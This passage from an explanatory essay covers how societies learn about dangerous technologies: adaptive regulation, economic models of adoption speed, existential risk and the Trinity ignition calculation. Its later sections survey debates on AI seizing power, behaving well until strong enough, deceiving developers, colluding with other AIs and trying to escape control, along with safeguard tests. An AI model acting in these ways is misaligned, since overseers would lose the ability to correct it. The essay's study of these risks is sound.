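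An experimental ban offers the most protection and the most reliable evidence, but it would need a new law in the United States. Wansley accepts that it wouldn't suit harms that take decades to appear, or catastrophic risks, for which experiments may be impossible or unethical. Sandboxes are easier to set up, but they are voluntary, and firms have little reason to enter the products they are most worried about. A firm that wants to know whether its product will sell may also design a test that reveals little about harm. Adaptive regulation can cover a whole industry for as long as necessary, but it depends on the government keeping its promise to review the rules.

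### Do the reviews happen?

Regulators often don't go back and revise their rules in light of new evidence. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for US programmes that had committed to re-examining a rule and had also gathered new evidence to inform the review. Only five of their 32 candidates qualified. Six of the rejected ones were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers couldn't confirm that any of those reviews had happened. The road safety agency had produced a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff didn't know of any rule that had changed as a result.

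Air pollution regulation was the most developed of the five successes. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on common pollutants every five years. The agency has repeatedly missed the deadline, and it began several reviews only after lawsuits. Even so, it has changed many of the limits, loosening some and tightening others. It first regulated all the soot and dust suspended in the air. When research showed that smaller particles were more dangerous, it switched to those under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme timed to inform the reviews.

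McCray and colleagues found candidate programmes partly by asking lawyers and officials, so they may have missed some. But the contrast between the air pollution reviews and the broken promises suggests that a commitment to review a rule needs both a legal deadline that outsiders can enforce and money for research. This matters for proposals such as *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), which recommends making adaptive regulation the default for new technologies, including AI.

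### What small trials miss

Small trials miss harms that exist only at scale, such as smog. A trial among adult smokers, for instance, wouldn't show whether e-cigarettes would become fashionable with teenagers. Making each stage larger than the last helps, but the final step is often by far the biggest. A drug that 3,000 people took in trials may have a million users within a few years of approval.

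Keeping options open can also make it harder to learn. American power companies bought several generations of reactors from different manufacturers and partly customised them for each site, so, as Morone and Woodhouse point out, a lesson from one reactor often didn't apply to the next. They thought France's more standardised system made learning easier. But reactors built to the same design share its flaws, so a country could compromise by choosing two or three designs and building many of each.

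Small steps may also be too slow. Genus and Stirling acknowledge that climate change is a problem for Collingridge's approach because responding to it seems to require rapid, large-scale change. Many small steps can add up to a transformation, but Genus and Stirling think the tension remains.

Finally, firms have reasons to skip stages. A company pays for each trial and loses sales while it waits, but other people suffer much of the harm if the product is dangerous. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* reports that drug companies have increasingly used faster routes to approval, which often require fewer and shorter trials. One of these, accelerated approval, lets a company sell a drug based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and confirm later that patients do better. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated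 Approval* reports that the FDA approved 52 new cancer drugs this way between 2011 and 2020, and that 36 of them later needed a new warning or other safety action. Half of those actions came within 2.2 years of approval.

Cancer drugs are often toxic, so many would probably have needed new warnings even after longer trials. Someone dying of cancer may also reasonably prefer an uncertain drug now to a better-tested one in three years. That argument is much weaker for a product whose users are healthy, or whose risks fall on people who never chose to use it.

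## How fast to adopt when use reveals the harm

Staged trials limit how many people a mistake can hurt, but someone still has to decide how quickly each stage should follow the last. Economists have recently modeled this decision, mostly with AI in mind. In each model, a society learns over time about a new technology that may be harmful. One model implies that the society should adopt the technology slowly, another that it should often adopt quickly, and a third that the government should set a speed limit and change it as evidence arrives. The advice differs mainly because the economists make different assumptions about how people learn.

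### What waiting is worth

Suppose a country gains 1 a year from using a technology if it is safe and loses 3 a year if it is harmful, and there is a 20 per cent chance that it is harmful. Using it for a year is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average. The country is planning for two years, and after the first, a study will show whether the technology is harmful.

If nobody can withdraw the technology once it is in use, adopting it now is worth 0.4 over the two years. Waiting for the study is worth 0.8, because the country gains nothing in the first year but then adopts only if the technology is safe. So the country should wait, even though adopting now would bring a net gain on average. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in 1974, using the example of developing a wilderness that nobody could restore.

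If the country can withdraw the technology, it should adopt now. It gains 0.2 on average in the first year and 0.8 in the second, for a total of 1.

Waiting also loses its advantage if there is no study and people can learn only by using the technology. In that case, a country that waits knows no more in the second year than in the first, and its expected gain is only 0.2. Delay is therefore justified only if the choice is hard to undo and people can learn about the technology without using it.

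### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that both conditions hold. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back.

Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is. As long as nothing goes wrong, Bayes' rule gives

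dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Each year without a disaster is mild evidence of safety. In the paper's example, μ starts at 20 per cent and λ is 0.05, so a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, μ has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after 40 to about 3 per cent.

The equation doesn't include the number of sectors using the technology, so society learns just as fast if nobody uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption partly for simplicity, but they also think people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

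A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain now exceeds the loss it risks by getting stuck. Let O and N be its yearly output with the old and new technologies. Leaving out differences in how well the new technology suits each sector, the rule is to switch if

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]

On the right, μλ is the yearly chance of a disaster and η is the chance that the sector then can't switch back. The bracket is the loss from being stuck with the new technology for ever. It adds the old technology's lost output to the damage from the new one, which is d times the new technology's output, and then subtracts the new technology's output. Dividing by the discount rate ρ minus the growth rate g adds up all future years.

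Suppose the damage in a sector would be three times output and the chance of getting stuck is one half. The discount rate is 4 per cent, and the two technologies start out equally good, but the old one grows by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent. In year 10 the new technology would raise the sector's output by 6 per cent, but the expected loss is 66 per cent of a year's output, so the sector should wait. The gain and the expected loss balance in about year 35, when the gain has grown to 23 per cent and μ has fallen to 4 per cent. Acemoglu and Lensman vary the damage from one to five times output across sectors and find that the whole economy should take about 40 years to adopt the technology.

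If the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A faster-growing technology offers more, but it also does more damage if it goes wrong, because the damage grows with its abilities. For a sector with damage of three times output, the loss from being stuck is 143 times the technology's yearly output at the lower growth rate and 1,000 times at the higher one. Delay also matters less when growth is fast, because most of the benefits are in the distant future and a society that waits a few years still gets nearly all of them.

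Applied year by year, the rule implies that adoption should start earlier but spread more slowly when growth is faster. The first sectors should adopt the faster technology in about year 9, compared with year 18 for the slower one. By year 40, the faster technology should be in only about 30 per cent of sectors, compared with 78 per cent for the slower one.

The paradox depends on the damage being larger than the benefits. If a sector's benefits would still exceed the damage from a disaster, faster growth is a reason for it to adopt sooner. The numbers also depend heavily on guesses. If a disaster would typically arrive within 5 years instead of 20, years without one would be much stronger evidence of safety, and society could finish adopting the slower technology in about 21 years instead of 43. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about these values. Their example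 gives good reason to think the best pace could be slow, but it doesn't reliably show how many years to wait.

Left alone, firms would adopt too soon because they bear only part of the damage. In one version of the example, a firm that would do damage worth four times its output considers only half of that damage, and the economy finishes adopting the slower technology about 12 years too early. The government could correct this by taxing each sector for the expected damage that its firms ignore. It could also keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until μ has fallen.

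### Learning by use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead makes adoption the source of information about harm. The model has two periods, and in the first, society chooses what share x of full adoption to allow. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this by the end of that period is also x, so discovery is certain with full adoption and impossible with none.

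Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4. The chance that it is harmful is 28 per cent, and society values the second period at 0.9 times the first. The expected value of one period of full adoption is 1 − 0.28 × 4 = −0.12, so society should not adopt the technology if it cannot learn more about the harm.

If society can reverse its decision, it should adopt fully. It loses 0.12 on average in the first period but finds out whether the technology is harmful. There is a 72 per cent chance that it is harmless, in which case society gains 1 in the second period. Otherwise society withdraws it. The total is

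−0.12 + 0.9 × 0.72 × 1 = 0.53

Gans finds that even a society that expects to lose from a technology at first may benefit from adopting it quickly.

If adoption is irreversible, society can expand in the second period but can't retreat. There are three possibilities:

- The technology is harmless (probability 0.72). Society adopts it fully and gains 1.
- It is harmful but nobody has noticed (probability 0.28 × (1 − x)). Society adopts it fully and loses 3.
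- It is harmful and people have noticed (probability 0.28 × x). Society stays at x and loses 3x.

Adding the first period gives a total value of

−0.12x + 0.9 × [0.72 − 0.84(1 − x) − 0.84x²] = −0.108 + 0.636x − 0.756x²

This is highest when x = 0.636/(2 × 0.756), or about 42 per cent. If no harm appears at that level, the chance that the technology is harmful falls to 18 per cent, low enough to justify full adoption. But the plan is worth only 0.03, compared with 0 for never adopting the technology and −0.23 for adopting it fully at once.

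Now suppose that time alone reveals half of harmful cases, whatever the level of use, which Gans calls "lab learning". Society should then wait. In the second period there is a 72 per cent chance that the technology is harmless and a 14 per cent chance that it is harmful but undetected, so waiting is worth 0.9 × (0.72 − 0.14 × 3) = 0.27. Adopting fully at once would add the first period's loss of 0.12 without revealing anything more, so it would be worth only 0.15 even if society could reverse the decision.

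| What reveals the harm | Is adoption reversible? | Best choice in the first period | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Yes | Adopt fully | 0.53 |
| Use | No | Adopt about 42% | 0.03 |
| Time (half of harmful cases) | Yes or no | Wait | 0.27 |
| Nothing | Yes or no | Don't adopt | 0 |

The benefit, the damage and the initial chance of harm are the same in every row. Two people could agree on all three and still disagree about whether to adopt, because one thinks use is the only way to learn and the other doesn't.

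Some formulas in Gans's 2024 draft don't follow from his payoffs. When adoption is reversible, society should adopt if b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b is positive, where b is the benefit, d the damage, μ the chance of harm and δ the discount factor. That means μ must be below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), or about 39 per cent in this example. The draft uses d − δb as the denominator, which gives 61 per cent. It would therefore support full adoption at a 50 per cent chance of harm, where the expected loss is 0.55.

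With irreversible adoption, the draft's formula for the best share is slightly wrong, and the draft doesn't properly compare that share with not adopting at all. It recommends partial adoption as long as the chance of harm is below about 33 per cent, but partial adoption is better than not adopting only up to about 28.6 per cent. At 30 per cent, it would lose about 0.07. These errors make adoption look attractive in too many cases, but they don't affect the main argument. Gans (2025) reached the same general conclusions in the version he published in *Economic Policy*.

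Learning by use can also make people more cautious. If the chance of harm is 20 per cent, the expected benefit of adoption exceeds the expected harm, so a society that expected to learn nothing would adopt fully. But if it expects to learn from use and can't withdraw the technology, it should adopt only about 69 per cent at first. Gans's advice to speed up therefore applies most clearly when people can withdraw the technology.

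### How much does use reveal?

Gans assumes that full use reveals every harm within one period. If it reveals only some of them, the case for fast adoption is weaker. In the reversible example, full adoption is worth the initial loss only if it reveals at least 30 per cent of harmful cases before society has to decide again. Early use of asbestos would have failed this test, because the cancers took decades to appear.

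The model also assumes that information grows in proportion to use, so a trial with 1 per cent of users has only a 1 per cent chance of revealing a harm. This assumption is much too pessimistic for a common side effect of a drug, which a few hundred patients may be enough to reveal, and too optimistic for harms that appear only at scale, such as smog.

If a small test reveals a lot, society can learn from use without adopting a technology widely. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether an AI system needs a limited test, then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. In Gans's example, a test on 1 per cent of users that revealed half of harmful cases would be worth almost exactly as much as waiting for a laboratory to find them.

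Gans thinks laboratory testing works best for physical products and worst when people change their behaviour in response to a technology. A short study might find that AI discourages students by making their work harder to assess, but miss the new ways of learning that develop later. A social media algorithm might seem harmless in a test but change how people behave once millions use it.

These harms and benefits are hard to study in advance, but they are also hard to reverse. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans accepts that this is likely true of AI's unintended consequences, and he recommends more small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. His practical advice is therefore closer to the 42 per cent case than to immediate full adoption.

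We learn nothing by waiting unless someone uses the time to run tests or study the people already exposed. As Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument points out, the case for a pause depends on learning during it.

### An adaptive speed limit

Real societies usually learn about a technology both as it spreads and as time passes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for this by letting information depend on both. Some evidence may appear only when the technology has spread far enough and enough time has passed, as with a rare side effect that takes years to develop.

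In their model a firm controls the technology, and nobody can reverse its spread. The firm may know more about the danger than the regulator does. It also takes more risk than society would like, because it bears too little of the harm or keeps too much of the gain.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which works like this:

1. The regulator works out how far it would let the technology spread by now if it controlled the technology itself, given everything it knows.
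2. It makes that level a hard cap. The firm may stay below the cap without any penalty, but may not exceed it.
3. As time passes and use grows, the regulator updates its beliefs. It raises the cap if the evidence is reassuring and holds it if the evidence is worrying.

As a rough illustration, the regulator in Gans's irreversible example would cap adoption at 42 per cent in the first period. In the second, it would remove the cap if no harm had appeared and keep it otherwise. A firm that bore only half the damage would prefer to adopt fully from the start, which would leave society with an expected loss of 0.23.

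The regulator doesn't know what the firm knows or exactly how much risk it wants to take. A policy's worst case is the combination of the firm's knowledge and risk appetite that produces the worst result for society. Their first theorem shows that no policy has a better worst case than the adaptive speed limit.

The reason is roughly that, once the cap is in place, the firm's private knowledge can help society but not harm it. If the firm knows nothing extra, the regulator does as well as it would by controlling the technology itself. If the firm knows more, it may decide to stay below the cap. Because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, society would agree with any decision by the firm that the technology is too dangerous to expand.

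The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep its word. A government might announce a strict policy and later prefer another, and a firm that expects this has less reason to take the policy seriously. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if a technology has a finite number of possible levels, then among the policies with the best worst case, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator never has reason to replace. This is useful because many promises to review rules aren't kept. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a real regulator will collect the evidence or resist lobbying.

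Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), explains why they prefer a hard cap to a tax. It describes a danger they call "weak optimism". As long as no disaster happens, a firm grows just hopeful enough to continue, even though society, with the same beliefs, would want to stop. When the harm is rare and extreme, this can go on until the disaster happens. A cap stops the firm, but a tax that seems high enough may not.

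Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say what the limit for AI should be. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and developers have learned a lot by building them. But a few years without significant harm are weak evidence against harms that are rare or slow to appear.

### Can anyone enforce the pace?

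In all three models, a government can control the pace of adoption. That assumption is reasonable for a nuclear power station but much less so for software that anyone can copy.

Even when only a few companies have the technology, the regulator needs to see what they are doing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) compares several proposals for slowing AI development. A regulator enforcing a minimum share of computing power for safety research has to know how each company uses its computers. A regulator enforcing a cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe needs outside assessors who can estimate that risk, which is much harder. A speed limit also requires someone to measure how far the technology has spread or how capable it has become.

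Li Gan's model also shows that the benefit of delay depends heavily on how people use the extra time. It assumes an AI company can delay its work by at most 12 months before a rival catches up. To keep the monthly risk of losing control of its AI below a chosen cap, the company must learn enough about safety to reduce the danger about 57-fold. In the main example, this takes at least 17 months, even if all the company's computing power goes to safety research. The company would take 18 months to reach its most advanced system without a delay, so it has 30 months in total, which is barely enough to stay under the cap. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the example assumes, no policy can meet both the deadline and the cap. These numbers come from one group's judgments about AI, because nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

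### Rivals

A government that slows a technology at home may only let another country get ahead. None of the three models includes this possibility. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites earlier models in which competition weakens the incentive to be safe and shifts resources towards speed.

Competition doesn't always lead to a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race if the risk is low, but if it is high, each has reason to slow down even if no government requires it. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

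Slowing down is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because one can build up a lead before the other notices. The firms also hold back only because the disaster would ruin them, so they have no such reason to slow down if the harm falls on other people, as it did with leaded petrol.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that even powerful countries would lose by racing to build highly capable AI. They think a race would greatly increase the risk of catastrophe, and they doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. If they are right, a country that slows down gives up less than its leaders may fear. But the leaders have to believe this to act on it, and people who have learned little about the danger may disagree about how large it is.

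Rivals can also make a country want to wait. In Gans's reversible example, a country that adopts first gains 0.53. If it lets another country go first and learns from the results, it avoids the initial loss and gains 0.65. Each country would so prefer the other to take the risk, but if both wait, neither learns anything. Whether countries rush or wait depends on whether being first is worth more than learning from another country's adoption.

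### Measuring the damage

Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage in lost output and assume that society cares only about the average result, so a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 counts the same as a certain loss of 1. They acknowledge that risk aversion could greatly change the best choice. Gans also subtracts damage directly from benefits. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model can use a broader measure of well-being, but the regulator must still choose one before calculating the speed limit.

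Short objected to Wildavsky that adding up benefits and harms leaves out fairness, and the same objection applies to these models. In them, the best speed of adoption would be the same whether a drug like DES harmed its users or their children.

Discounting raises a similar problem because it makes slow harms look small, and these are the harms that early use is least likely to reveal. At 4 per cent a year, damage that occurs in 50 years counts about 14 per cent as much as the same damage today. Discounting makes sense for money, which people can invest in the meantime, but it is harder to justify for illnesses and deaths.

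A finite amount of lost output is an especially poor measure of human extinction, which no later growth could make up for.

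## Catastrophes that leave no second attempt

Every disaster described so far left people who could find out what had gone wrong and change the rules. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that some disasters would not, so people can't manage them by trial and error. That method works only if someone survives the error and can still act on what they learned. If a technology might cause a disaster that leaves nobody able to do that, people have to identify the danger and prevent it the first time.

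Bostrom defined existential risks as those that could wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce what it can achieve. Few large harms meet this definition. He counted a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable, for example, because humanity could eventually recover, although many of the war's victims would not. But an existential catastrophe doesn't have to kill everyone. People living under a permanent worldwide tyranny might understand what mistake had led to it and still be unable to correct it.

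Suppose a technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year. Humanity then has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century and a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years. Ordinary hazards tend to become less dangerous over time because each accident gives people a reason to reduce the risk. The risk of extinction stays the same unless people reduce it before the accident happens.

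An article from the IEET, a technology think tank, objects that a catastrophe is much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. That may be true, but trial and error would still be a terrible way to learn if one error could kill half the world's population.

A better objection is that people can learn from smaller errors of the same kind. Bostrom accepted this for asteroids, since small impacts help scientists estimate how often large ones happen. He thought most of the serious existential risks had no such precedent. If he was right, people have to rely on theory for those risks, as Wildavsky conceded they must when learning from experience is unsafe.

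### What survivors can't see

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that humanity's long survival is weaker evidence for the rarity of existential catastrophes than it seems. Survivors always look back on a past without extinction, however dangerous that past was. This is an observation selection effect, meaning that the evidence is skewed because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

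Their example is a supervolcano that has a 50 per cent chance of erupting in a given period. If it erupts, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. About 500 have no eruption, and people survive on all of them. The other 500 have an eruption, and people survive on only 50. People are therefore left to study the rocks on 550 planets, and they find traces of an eruption on 50 of them. Survivors who estimated the risk from these traces would put it at about 9 per cent, when the true chance was 5.5 times as high.

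If P is the chance of a catastrophe and Q is the chance of surviving it, the share of survivors with a catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If a catastrophe would kill everyone, no survivors could find one in their past, however likely it was. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical records therefore can't be used to estimate the risk of an event that would certainly cause extinction. They recommend using evidence that doesn't depend on humanity's survival, where it exists. For example, astronomers can count the asteroids that cross Earth's path instead of relying on craters.

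Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out half of the evidence. Survivors are also more likely to live on a safe planet, and in Thomas's view the two effects cancel out. Suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is 10 per cent on 10,000 planets and 50 per cent on another 10,000, and that people have a 10 per cent chance of surviving each eruption, as before. After ten periods, people will have survived with exactly one eruption in their past on about 387 of the safer planets, but on only about 10 of the more dangerous ones. So people who find one eruption in ten periods should think the true chance is much more likely to be 10 per cent, as their record suggests, than 50 per cent.

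Thomas compares the dispute to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. Normally, someone who catches only large fish with this net learns nothing about whether the pond has small ones. But if somebody designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the large holes are evidence that it has no small fish. Thomas thinks humanity's existence is similarly evidence that fatal catastrophes are uncommon, because people would probably not be here otherwise.

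His argument is convincing if people can treat their own existence as evidence, which philosophers dispute. For a new technology, however, this dispute matters less than how short the record is. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Even without a selection effect, such a record is compatible, by the rule of three, with a yearly risk of nearly 4 per cent.

### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

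In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group of colleagues at Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air. The bomb's heat might cause nitrogen nuclei to fuse, which would release more heat and fuse more nitrogen, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled to Michigan to discuss the danger with his superior, Arthur Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* describes their meeting.

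Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, did a calculation and found that the reaction was "just incredibly unlikely", as he later told the journalist John Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out a fuller version in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, codenamed Trinity. According to Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, the argument went like this:

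1. The reaction can spread only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy.
2. The gain depends on how often nitrogen nuclei fuse when they meet. Nobody had measured this, so the physicists estimated it from the size of the nuclei, which was likely to make it too high.
3. They also assumed that each fusion released as much useful energy as possible.
4. Electrons in the hot air give off X-rays. The surrounding air is transparent to these, so their energy escapes.
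5. At every temperature the physicists considered, the air lost energy faster than it gained it, so the reaction would die out.

The physicists only had to show that even an exaggerated rate of fusion was too low to cause a catastrophe, so they did not need to know the true rate. In the early 1950s, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure it and found that fusion was even less likely than the report had assumed. For security reasons, nobody directly told the young physicists taking the measurements why they mattered. These measurements are better evidence of safety than the world's survival of the Trinity test, because no selection effect can distort them.

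Still, the calculation left some doubt. The safety margin shrank as the temperature rose, and the report made an exception for bombs much more powerful than those then planned. It called for further work because its argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Within a few years Teller and others were designing hydrogen bombs up to a thousand times as powerful as the Trinity bomb, so the measurements seemed worth making.

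The physicists also seem to have disagreed about how sure they were. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the test after calculating the odds of disaster at slightly less than one in three million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* gives the figure as three in a million, which is nine times higher. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there was no chance whatever. In an article that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists put online in 2020, Bethe also argued that the air around a bomb gets much less hot than the explosive core, because most of the bomb's weight is inert material. He told Horgan that his only worry at the Trinity test was that a part he had helped to design might not work.

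*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains why it is hard to justify a probability of disaster as low as one in three million. A calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and a 1 in 100 chance of disaster if it does. This adds 1 in 100,000 to the risk, making the total about 30 times the calculated figure. Checking the argument for mistakes could therefore lower the estimate far more than making the arithmetic more precise.

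American weapons scientists did make a serious mistake a few years later. They expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb they tested in 1954, to have the power of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. It had the power of 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The ignition calculation was safer because it was deliberately pessimistic, while the Castle Bravo figure was a best guess. But being pessimistic about one reaction doesn't protect against another that nobody has thought of.

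The physicists had good grounds for ruling out a global catastrophe before they carried out the test that might have caused it. This is a clear counterexample to the claim that people can learn about a technology's consequences only by trial and error. But the problem was unusually easy, because the danger came from a physical process that obeyed well-understood laws, and nitrogen behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested.

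### The first critical attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think AI presents a much harder version of this problem. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than people at almost everything. They argue that developers must align it (make it reliably act as people intend) on the first critical attempt. In the book's online material, reproduced in a comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they say that developers have to do this work before an AI is powerful enough to kill them, and that the results must still hold once it is.

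Results from weaker AIs might not carry over to a more powerful one, because only the more powerful AI could succeed in seizing power. People would stop a weak AI that tried, so it might behave well even if its goals were unsafe, and developers couldn't tell from its good behaviour whether they were. They would find out only when an AI was strong enough to succeed, and by then it would be too late to fix the problem.

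In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky says that people could probably solve alignment if they had a hundred years and could keep retrying. He compares today's methods to the sigmoid, a complicated mathematical function that researchers used in neural networks for decades before they adopted a simpler one that worked much better. He expects developers to be using similarly fragile methods when they make the first attempt that matters.

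His 2026 post *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives the Mars Observer as an example from ordinary engineering. NASA launched this $813 million probe in 1992 and lost contact with it 11 months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser had slowly leaked past a valve during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had plenty of experience with spacecraft, but it couldn't reach this one to repair it.

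People sometimes succeed at difficult things on the first try. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) gives the example of the Moon landing, which engineers prepared for by practising in similar situations where less was at stake. He also points out that almost any action can be a critical attempt. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water would have no chance to learn from the mistake if it contained a deadly poison, but this is no reason to worry because it almost certainly doesn't. So the argument about AI also depends on failure being reasonably likely and on developers being unable to learn enough from safer systems to prevent it.

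Critics mainly dispute the second claim. *A non-review* objects that the book assumes a sharp threshold between ordinary and superintelligent AI. If capabilities grow gradually, each new system will be only a little stronger than one developers have already studied, and earlier systems may help with the research. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay setting out the institute's case, thinks that three years of work on nearly human-level AI would make a takeover about three times less likely. This is only one person's judgment, but it illustrates how much the risk may depend on the pace of progress.

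Even if an AI's abilities grow gradually, its behaviour could change suddenly. An AI with a 10 per cent chance of taking over might try if it expected a stronger rival to appear soon. This attempt would probably fail and give people a warning. But another AI might behave well until its chance reached 95 per cent, giving people no warning.

Other critics expect milder failures to come before dangerous ones. The AI researcher Sam Marks, quoted by a commenter on *Irretrievability*, thinks AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods. Developers have already caught AI systems misbehaving in tests.

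Developers can also use these early failures to test their safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* compares this approach to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers may not be able to align an AI perfectly, but they could build several ways to detect and correct problems. This form of trial and error depends on the safeguards still working when the AI is strong enough to resist correction.

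Carlsmith would prefer to avoid a critical attempt by ensuring that no single AI could ever defeat the rest of the world. He thinks this is possible but may require other powerful AIs to keep each one in check. Those AIs might then be able to take over together, which he considers much harder to prevent.

Yudkowsky and his critics agree that people can learn something from weaker AI systems, but disagree about whether it will be enough. Some evidence could help settle this. Developers could test the same safeguard, unchanged, on successive models. If it caught 99, 98 and then 97 per cent of planted sabotage attempts, they could reasonably hope that the decline would stay slow. If it fell from 98 per cent to 60 per cent between one model and the next, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares. Developers could also check whether models behave differently when an opportunity to cause harm appears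 to be real, and measure whether fixing a problem takes longer than building a stronger model.

Bad results from these tests would be more informative than good ones. A safeguard that fails on the next model can't be trusted on a much stronger one. But even a long series of successes wouldn't include a test on an AI that could take over, so people would have to extrapolate. A theory could make up for the missing test, as the calculation that the atomic bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere did, but nobody has a comparable worst-case calculation for the behaviour of a superintelligent AI.

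### Near misses

People can sometimes estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened by counting near misses. Suppose a factory has three safeguards, each of which fails in one emergency out of ten, and a disaster happens only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, exactly two safeguards will fail in 27 of every 1,000 emergencies and all three will fail in one. Near misses are then 27 times as common as disasters, so managers can estimate the danger after seeing a few. But if a single power cut can disable all three safeguards, there will be fewer near misses for each disaster, and managers who use the same calculation will underestimate the danger.

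Software provides some evidence that serious failures have milder precursors. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, by the risk analyst Woody Epstein, describes Herbert Hecht's study of software failures caused by unusual conditions. All the software that failed when three rare events happened together had also failed, perhaps less severely, with two. Three-quarters of the software that failed with two had also failed with one. However, Hecht found that the failures left in well-tested systems tend to be rare and severe, because testing has removed the common ones. Epstein thinks the same is true of nuclear plants, so an operator with an excellent record should take the first sign of trouble especially seriously.

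People often take a near miss as a sign that they are safe. In 2012 Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin reported experiments on how people respond to near misses with hazards such as hurricanes. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen underestimated the danger and took more risks afterwards. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to protect themselves. NASA seems to have taken the first view when it treated the Atlantis launch as a success despite the loose foam. Aviation's confidential reporting system, in which pilots describe what nearly went wrong, encourages the second view.

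On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches. The incident could be taken as evidence that the system was safe, because a person was there to catch the error, or that it was unsafe, because the equipment had failed and another officer might have believed the warning.

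To choose between these readings, people need to know what prevented the disaster and whether it would work again. A safeguard designed for the problem that has stopped it many times is some evidence of safety, but an officer's good judgment on one night is much weaker evidence. The same question applies when a developer catches an AI trying to escape the developer's control. If the AI failed only because it made a mistake, the safeguards may not stop a more capable AI.

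## Releasing AI systems to learn from their use

AI companies discover many of their models' faults only when people start using them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a policy based on this called iterative deployment, which means releasing successive AI systems to the public partly in order to learn from their use. A company that follows it does roughly this:

1. It tests a new model for dangers it already knows about, such as whether the model would help someone make a weapon.
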